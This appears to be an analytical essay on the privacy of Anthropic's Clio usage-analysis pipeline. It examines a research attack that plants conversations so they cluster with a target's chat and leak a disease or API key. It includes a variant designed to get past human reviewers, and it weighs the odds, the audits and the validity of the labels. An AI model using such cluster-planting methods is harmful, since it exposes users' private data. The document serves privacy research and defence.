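The paper's main claim is that the attack extracts the disease from up to 65% of the medical chats with nearly 100% precision. The attacker answered only when a description matched the target and named a disease. With the Qwen models, this happened for 65 of the 100 patients, and 98% of those answers were right. With Claude models, the attacker answered for only 17 patients but was right every time.

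An early version of the paper gave more prominence to another figure, 39% for Claude. This counts correct answers for all 100 patients, with the attacker guessing whenever the descriptions don't help. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed correctly for 22% of the patients when given the same personal details and list of diseases but nothing from Clio.

| | Claude models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
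| Planted conversations joined the target's cluster | 43% | 89% |
| Attacker gave a confident answer | 17% | 65% |
| Confident answers that were right | 100% | 98% |
| Right answers when the attacker always answers | 39% | 81% |
| Right answers from guessing without Clio | 22% | 22% |

About half of the 39% seems to come from ordinary guessing. If the attacker is sure about 17 patients and guesses the other 83 with 22% accuracy, about 18 of the guesses will be right, for a total of 35 out of 100. The actual figure is slightly higher because, in that test, a language model read the descriptions and could use indirect clues. A simple text search reached 34%.

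The attack's advantage over guessing also shrinks when the guessing improves. When the researchers gave the guessing model an example of each disease, it was right 36% of the time without Clio. The success rate of the text-search attack on the Claude version then rose from 34% to 44%, so its advantage fell from 12 percentage points to 8. The advantage fell for all four model families, although Annamalai and colleagues describe it as constant.

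The confident answers are therefore a better measure of what Clio leaks. Clio can't prevent someone from guessing that Ruth has Parkinson's based on her age and tremor, and that guess reveals nothing from her conversation. A confident answer comes from the conversation, and the attacker knows which answers to trust.

The gap between Qwen and Claude probably comes mostly from the first step of the pipeline, summarization. The attack needs a summary that still contains the disease and enough other detail to join the planted cluster. Qwen's summaries kept the disease in 73% of chats, and the planted conversations joined the right cluster in 89% of cases. If these were independent, both would happen 65% of the time, which matches the observed share of confident answers. Claude's rates were 49% and 43%, which would give 21%, fairly close to the observed 17%. A company that wants to resist this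 attack should probably start by improving its summaries.

### Extracting an API key

An attacker can partly predict a disease from symptoms, so Annamalai and colleagues also attacked their 100 chats containing API keys, which nobody can guess. The attacker knows only the company's name and the kind of app the company wants. With the Claude models and 1,000 WildChat conversations, the attack recovered the key from all 56 chats whose summaries still contained it.

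Neither the clustering nor the description step stopped a single key, so only one of Clio's layers did anything in this test.

The 56% figure is probably too high for ordinary chats, because these users had demanded an exact copy of the key. Their chats also followed one template, which made them easy to match. The medical test is a better guide to how often a summary would include a secret that the user had not asked the chatbot to repeat.

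### Larger samples

Clio's real runs use far more than 1,000 conversations, so the researchers also tried larger samples, adjusting the number of clusters to keep the average cluster size at 50. They used new patients and gave the attacker five symptoms instead of one. To save money, they described only the cluster containing the planted conversations, after checking that this barely changed the results.

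| Conversations analysed | Confident answers, Claude models | Right answers when the attacker always answers | Right answers from guessing without Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 63% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 54% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 52% | 50% |

Larger samples have more clusters, each covering a narrower subject. A sample of 1,000 conversations had about 20 clusters, and a sample of 100,000 had about 2,000. Almost any medical question may be grouped with the planted ones when there are only 20 clusters, but a small difference in wording can put the target in another cluster when there are 2,000.

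Each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot used about 250,000 conversations, so the success rate there might be below 2%. But the 2% figure is based on only two patients out of 100, so the true rate at the size tested could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Real runs may also have larger clusters, which would be more likely to include both the target and the planted conversations but would mix them with more conversations from other people.

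Annamalai and colleagues argue that even two patients matter, because a privacy system should protect the person at greatest risk, not just the average user. European regulators take a similar view of anonymisation. The researchers also conclude that running any version of Clio on only 1,000 or 10,000 conversations is inherently unsafe. This is a fair warning to smaller companies that might copy the published design, since they may have too few conversations to hide anyone.

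### The dispute over feasibility

In its August 2026 threat model, Anthropic accepts that someone could plant conversations, but calls the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an attacker doesn't know when to plant conversations or what question Clio will be used to answer about them. The planted conversations also have to be selected in the random sample, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

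Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers may know how a study is designed, and that people have already used large numbers of fake accounts to send traffic to Claude.

The first reply exposes a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. In its threat model, Anthropic treats an outsider who plants conversations and a malicious researcher who shapes a study as separate threats. It dismisses the outsider because they wouldn't know the study's question, and the researcher because Anthropic reviews the study design and tries it on WildChat first. But a researcher could also plant conversations, or tell someone else the question. The trial run wouldn't reveal the plan, because the planted conversations would be in Claude's traffic, not in WildChat, and the question itself could be innocent.

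A researcher might also guess the timing. For one study in the pilot, Anthropic chose a period spanning a Claude model's release so that the research group METR could compare usage before and after. Anyone who knew this could have guessed the period by watching for the release.

There is no sign that any of the pilot's researchers did anything like this, and Anthropic had chosen three groups it already trusted. Anthropic (2026) has invited other researchers to express interest while it decides whether to expand the programme. The risk could grow if it does, because Anthropic may not know the new researchers as well.

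An outsider could also guess some of the questions. Anthropic gives the example of what task the user is working on, and many studies are likely to include a similar question. The pilot's questions about users' feelings and their roles in the work would be harder to guess.

The strongest evidence on the second point is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes companies that used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. At their peak, operators linked to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the operators quickly moved to another. The AI company Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts.

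These operations show that a well-funded attacker can get enough accounts, but they had a different purpose and possibly used a different product. Much of their traffic seems to have gone through the API, and Anthropic excludes API customers from its published research. The spam network that Anthropic found with Clio on the free version of Claude is a closer match, but Anthropic caught it because its conversations were so similar. Planted conversations must also be similar to form a cluster. Banning accounts protects a study only if Anthropic bans them before drawing the sample or removes their conversations afterwards.

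Human review is another obstacle to the attack. In the pilot, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and a description that gave a patient's age, gender and disease should have looked suspicious. So the researchers built a version of the attack that mostly kept age and gender out of the descriptions. It worked about as well as the original, with 64% of answers right for Claude models compared with 63%, including guesses. The researchers argue that this version could get past human reviewers, but they measured only what the descriptions contained.

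The Imperial College London audit doesn't settle the dispute because the auditors could not plant conversations. They received clusters from studies whose sampling had already finished.

### How sampling changes the odds

Sampling increases the number of conversations an attacker must plant. Suppose Claude had 100 million conversations, an invented figure, and a study sampled 250,000 of them, or one in 400. The attacker would have to plant 49 × 400 = 19,600 conversations to expect 49 in the sample.

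The number sampled would typically vary by about seven in either direction. About half the time it would be below 49, and Clio would discard the cluster unless other people's conversations made up the difference. Planting more conversations would help the cluster reach the minimum but make the target's summary less likely to be among the 50 that the larger model reads.

The number of planted conversations is not the main obstacle, since 19,600 is less than 1% of what the Alibaba-linked accounts sent on their busiest day. An attacker who didn't know the sampling dates could keep up the same rate all year, which would take about 510,000 conversations if the sampling window lasted two weeks, but they would have to avoid a ban for much longer.

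The target's conversation also has only a one in 400 chance of being sampled. This is the larger obstacle because the attacker can't improve those odds by planting more conversations.

| What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| The study samples the target's conversation | 1 in 400 |
| It samples at least 49 of the 19,600 planted ones | About 1 in 2 |
| The attack then works, at the rate for Claude models with 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms | 1 in 50 |
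| All three | About 1 in 40,000 |

Anthropic's pilot had three studies. Given these odds, Anthropic seems right that the effort is out of proportion to the reward for an attacker trying to learn about one particular person from one conversation.

The risk falls mainly on people who discuss their illness often. If Ruth had 50 conversations about her tremor during the period, the study would have about a 12% chance of sampling at least one, and the attack would work in about one in 850 studies, which is still a small risk.

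Annamalai and colleagues argue that sampling doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can stay silent after failed attempts and answer only when the right conversations are in the sample. This strategy works in their experiments, where the target is always in the data and nobody else is likely to match the description. With real traffic, the attacker can't tell whether a disease belongs to the target or to a stranger.

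Suppose 800 other women of Ruth's age ask Claude about a tremor, once each. The study would sample about two of them, and their conversations could join the planted cluster just as easily as Ruth's. If the description mentioned Parkinson's, that detail would be about 800 times as likely to come from one of those women as from Ruth. The 100% precision therefore wouldn't carry over to a real study unless the attacker knew enough about the target to rule out nearly everyone else. Knowing five symptoms might be enough for a rare illness but not for a common one.

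Sampling gives much less protection against an attacker who doesn't care whose secret they get. Someone who wants working API keys can use anyone's, and a sample of 250,000 conversations could contain many. Annamalai and colleagues leave such untargeted attacks to future work, and they don't know how well the clustering would group conversations as the attacker needs if several kinds were planted at once. Anthropic's argument about the reward is weakest for these attacks, because one set of planted conversations might expose several people.

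Ted thinks that sampling and restricted access probably made Clio safer in practice than the attack suggests, and that Clio might not even need differential privacy. Ted objects that Anthropic's original analysis didn't rely on either safeguard and presented the design itself as private, so another company might copy the design without the safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 threat model includes sampling as a defence, but restricted access no longer protects studies whose clusters have been published.

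Anthropic's plan to raise its minimum cluster sizes would help in two ways. With a minimum of 500 and the same sampling rate, the attacker would need 499 planted conversations in the sample, so would have to plant about 199,600. And if the larger model still read only 50 summaries, the target's would be among them just one time in ten. Anthropic would lose the second benefit if it also gave the model more summaries from each cluster to make the descriptions more accurate.

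## Reviewing and checking results before release

In August 2026 Anthropic released the clusters from three studies designed by outside researchers as a public download. A company can't recall a cluster description once people have copied it, so Anthropic added human checks to Clio's automatic ones. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data (Anthropic, 2026).

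### From proposal to release

Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people work with AI, and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time Claude Code saves programmers. The partnerships began in February 2026, and Anthropic describes the steps that followed.

1. Each group proposed research questions and wrote the facets to answer them. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording and looked for legal risks.
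2. Clio ran on WildChat, where the researchers could compare its answers with the conversations. They then revised their questions.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions.
4. Clio ran on about 250,000 Claude conversations for each study, all from April and May 2026.
5. Anthropic's staff read every cluster name and description, and edited or removed some.
6. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share first drafts, which Anthropic checked for accuracy. Anthropic later published the same files that the groups had received.

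Under the agreements, Anthropic could influence the findings only by objecting that they compromised user privacy, could help people break its usage policies, revealed confidential business information or were inaccurate.

Step 3 can prevent leaks that later steps would otherwise have to catch. A question such as "What does the user reveal about their employer?" prompts the model for details that the rest of the pipeline is meant to remove.

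The Stanford study shows how much data such a release contains. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May. They received 891 clusters across 17 facets, with each cluster's size, description and breakdown by every other facet. One facet sorts users into 153 countries, and another sorts their requests into 185 clusters. Crossing the two gives 28,305 cells with fewer than nine conversations each on average, so Clio's minimum sizes probably hide most of those cells. The tables also cross only two facets at a time, whereas Ruth Calloway's manager, in the earlier example, had to combine five to isolate her conversation.

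### What the staff removed

| Study | Clusters edited or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The percentages cover only clusters with written descriptions. For the tables of counts, Anthropic seems to have relied on Clio's automatic minimums.

Anthropic says it made these changes because of misuse, and it mentions no cluster that it removed for privacy. It shared most of the clusters that described people breaking its rules, because it thinks the public should know about them, but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. The affected clusters were larger than average in all three studies, and more than twice the average size in Stanford's. This fits Anthropic's explanation, because descriptions that expose a small group would more likely come from small clusters.

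What users attempted is not always easy to separate from how they did it. Shao and colleagues publish a cluster called "Escalates pressure to bypass refusals", whose description lists urgency, emotional stakes, social pressure and appeals to authority. That is a method, though perhaps too general to help anyone. Shao and colleagues describe the missing material more broadly than Anthropic does, as conversations that broke the company's usage policies. By either description the gaps are not random, so the data will understate some kinds of misuse.

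The staff would have noticed a name or a small company in a description. But they read the same two sentences as Clio's privacy auditor, so they were no more able to recognise a description that only Ruth's colleagues would connect with her.

### The outside audit

Anthropic also asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the clusters before publication. The lab studies privacy mainly by looking for weaknesses as an attacker would. Its researchers had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits, and the option to ask for more.

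The researchers could not identify any user or cause any of the harms Anthropic had asked them to attempt, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Besides raising its minimum cluster sizes and changing how Clio writes descriptions, Anthropic plans to run the researchers' linking method on future releases. The researchers' lab doesn't appear to have published its own report, so these details come from Anthropic.

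Anthropic's threat model assumes an attacker who has all the published data and knows Clio's prompts, the researchers' questions, the products sampled and the number of conversations. The attacker can also use the most capable AI models to help search the web, news archives, social media, public records and other chat datasets. The attack succeeds if it narrows a sensitive finding to a small set of real people, even if the attacker can't tell which of them it concerns.

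The threat model leaves out several other possibilities:

- People who know the target personally have information that the attacker lacks. Anthropic limits outside information to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain.
- Attackers might plant conversations or design a malicious study. Anthropic considered both and judged neither a serious risk, which Annamalai and colleagues dispute in the case of planting.
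- Anthropic's own staff use Clio internally, and its servers hold the raw conversations.
- A study might reveal facts about large groups or findings that embarrass Anthropic, and someone might try to distort its results. Anthropic does not count any of these as a privacy harm.
- A description might identify a widely used tool without connecting it to any identifiable person or organisation.

The first omission matters most for Ruth, whose colleagues know her age, her job and that her hand shakes. Anthropic based its attacker on the UK regulator's guidance, which includes people who ask around for more information. A colleague would probably learn little from a description that covers hundreds of strangers, but the audit didn't test this. Anthropic could test it by recruiting volunteers who use Claude and asking their friends to look for them in the clusters.

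Anthropic updated the threat model after the audit, and its passage about tools refers to the Imperial researchers' finding. Anthropic says the finding fell outside the threat model, but readers can't check this against the version the researchers used.

### What a failed attack shows

If m of the published descriptions could identify someone, and the auditors independently had a probability d of spotting each one, the probability that they would miss all of them would be (1 − d)^m.

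| Auditors' chance of spotting each leak | One leak in the release | Five leaks | Twenty leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% |

If capable auditors find no leaks, that is good evidence that a release doesn't contain many, but weak evidence that it doesn't contain one. Finding none would be much weaker evidence if the auditors usually missed leaks. Anthropic could have estimated the share of leaks its auditors catch by adding invented but identifiable descriptions to the files and counting how many they found, but it doesn't report such a test.

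At the costs other researchers have reported, the $1,000 in credits would pay for between 250 and 2,000 attempts to identify someone. Li spent less than $0.50 on each attempt to identify someone from an interview transcript, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The Stanford study alone has 891 clusters, so the auditors could have tried each cluster in the release about once, or concentrated on the ones that looked vulnerable.

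### Similar attacks on published interviews

The attacks on Anthropic's published interviews, described earlier, show that this kind of search can succeed when the text contains enough detail. The researchers checked their matches in different ways.

| Attack | Material searched | People or works matched | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists' interviews | 6 | Compared interviews and publications by hand |
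| *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* | 33 scientists' interviews | 9 | Judged the matches by hand |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 interviews | 43 | Repeated the search |
| Imperial audit | Clusters from three Clio studies | No users | Not applicable |

None of these researchers had the interviewees' real names to check against. Li's system gave seven matches its highest confidence rating, and Li rejected one after reading the interview and the papers. Some of the others were matches to a thesis, which identifies the interviewee because it has a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to a few people. In the second test, the agent named 11 scientists, but two didn't fit details in their transcripts. The remaining nine give a precision of 82%.

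Wen and Li repeated their searches because the same search can return different names. Their first pass gave a confident answer for 124 transcripts, but 60 of those answers were the dataset's own web page and three were businesses. After searching again for those 60, they had named individuals for 72 transcripts. They kept the 42 matches in which the same person came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. A second method, which asked the model only to find published works that fitted the interview, added one more.

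Of the 72 candidates, 30 failed the repeat test. An auditor who searches only once per cluster could accept a match that a repeat search wouldn't support, or miss one that a second search would find. Repetition doesn't prove a match, since a model can name the same wrong person four times.

It is much easier to identify someone from a whole transcript than from a cluster description, especially here, because the interviewer had asked scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. This difference supports Anthropic's choice to publish groups, but it doesn't measure how well the auditors would have spotted the rare description that identifies someone.

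The two releases also had different legal and ethical justifications. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that removing details was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but did not withdraw the data. Li objects that the interviewer told participants in the general workforce that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them, which could have led them to expect anonymity. Anthropic does not report getting consent from Claude users to publish their conversations, so the justification for the pilot's release depends on the clusters being anonymous.

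For later interviews that Claude users completed in December 2025, Anthropic promises that its researchers will read the answers without identifiers such as email addresses attached. The answers may still contain the career details that the attacks used.

### Clio's accuracy tests from 2024

Strong privacy protection makes mistakes harder to find, because nobody can compare a surprising result with the conversations behind it. The main evidence for Clio's accuracy is still the 2024 tests by Tamkin and colleagues. The table compares their results for ordinary and concerning conversations.

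| Test | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that reviewers judged accurate | 93% of 100 | 98% of 100 |
| Base cluster names that reviewers judged accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Higher-level cluster names that reviewers judged accurate | 95% | 99% |
| Artificial conversations that Clio matched to the right subject | 94% of 19,476 | 84% of 19,488 |

For the last row, random guessing would score about 5%. Tamkin and colleagues think the lower figure for concerning subjects partly reflects Claude's tendency to avoid them, which also made the artificial conversations worse. Some categories also overlapped. For example, a conversation about a fringe medical theory could belong under either conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific health practices.

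The last test is also fairly lenient. It checks whether Clio put a conversation under the right one of about 20 broad subjects, so confusing two kinds of investment advice would not count as an error.

Clio used Claude 3 Haiku for its summaries in these tests, while the Stanford group tested its questions with the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. More importantly, Anthropic warns that the figures apply only to conversation topics, so researchers can't cite them to support judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

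That warning applies to most of the Oxford study. Its early results include a link between Claude's warmth and users being more positive. If Claude judged both from the same transcript, its general impression of a pleasant conversation could explain some of that link.

### When a question works only in the trial

The researchers could read the WildChat conversations used in the trial, and OpenAI's team similarly used WildChat to check its classifiers. But Anthropic found that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. Tamkin and colleagues found that many of its users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, whereas coding and business tasks dominated on Claude.

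Anthropic gives no example of a question that failed this way, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose researchers ask, "What effect does the user want their writing to have on readers?" In WildChat, a user might want a horror story to frighten people or a sketch to make them laugh. Suppose the question suits 90% of WildChat conversations but only 40% of Claude's, and that the model makes up an answer whenever the question doesn't fit.

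If the researchers check ten WildChat conversations, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the question suits all ten and they see no problem. But on Claude conversations, 60% of the answers would be made up. For example, the model might report that someone fixing a database query wants to impress their colleagues, or that Ruth, who only wants to tell her employer about her illness, wants sympathy.

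Clio could put a user's conversation in a cluster called "Making emotional appeals to employers". The name could easily be harsher, since Clio's labels tend to emphasize the worst interpretation of a conversation. Anthropic has seen it label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The cluster could pass every privacy check because it is large and identifies nobody, but still misrepresent the people whose conversations are in it.

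In the pilot, Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets entirely because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Staff could not confirm this without reading conversations. The percentages of removed clusters given above exclude this facet.

Unlike Anthropic's own researchers, outside groups couldn't keep rerunning their questions, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The simplest way to handle questions that don't fit some conversations is to let the model answer "not applicable", or to ask first whether the question applies. In the invented example, researchers would then see that the question didn't fit 60% of conversations, and would know to reword it or limit their conclusions.

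The Stanford group used both methods, which affects how to read its results. Its classifier labeled 34% of conversations as having no task with clear stakes. Of the rest, 56% (about 37% of all conversations) involved work that was at least "consequential", meaning that it affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could do serious internal damage. Anthropic's announcement gives the figure as over half of Claude conversations, without mentioning that it excludes those with no clear stakes.

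### Other ways to check the labels

Shao and colleagues tested their questions by labelling ten WildChat conversations by hand for each facet and comparing their labels with Claude's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until they all matched. Because they kept testing on the same ten conversations, the final 100% doesn't show how well the questions would work on new ones. Even ten correct answers out of ten on new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

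They next ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. They measured variation with normalised entropy, H / log K, where H reflects how evenly the answers are spread over K categories. It is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75. A low score can reveal a useless question, but the measure doesn't test accuracy, since labels assigned at random would score close to 1. The same formula gives about 0.92 for the published Claude results, another sign that the trial data differed from the real traffic.

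Another check is to ask about the same thing in two ways, which the Stanford data happens to allow. The classifier labelled 12% of the conversations with clear stakes as "high-stakes", which is 7.9% of the whole sample. In a separate yes-or-no question, used to select conversations for a more detailed description, Claude identified high-stakes tasks in 7.8%. The close match suggests that Claude applied the definition consistently, though not necessarily correctly, because the same misunderstanding could affect both answers.

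The group's finding that 49.7% of conversations contain "friction", meaning anything that slows the user down, calls for more caution. It relies on Claude to spot problems, and Anthropic warns that Claude tends to flag even minor ones. If Claude caught 95% of the conversations with friction but also flagged a fifth of those without it, the true rate would be about 40%. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't validate their labels on Claude conversations.

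Friction was measured with a yes-or-no question. This is a better guide to how common something is than the sizes of written clusters, which change from one run to the next. Anthropic advises researchers to measure frequency with fixed categories and use written clusters only to learn what each category contains.

METR's study depends on Claude's estimates of how long a programming task would take without AI, so METR compared such estimates with the times developers had actually needed in an earlier study. The two were correlated, but they would be just as correlated if every estimate were twice as long as the actual time, which would make the estimated time savings far too large. A constant error like that would matter less for METR's main early result, that newer Claude models save more time than older ones, because it would largely cancel out when comparing models with each other.

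Researchers could check Oxford's questions in a similar way by asking consenting users, straight after a conversation, how they felt. A program could then compare their answers with Claude's labels without anyone reading the conversation.
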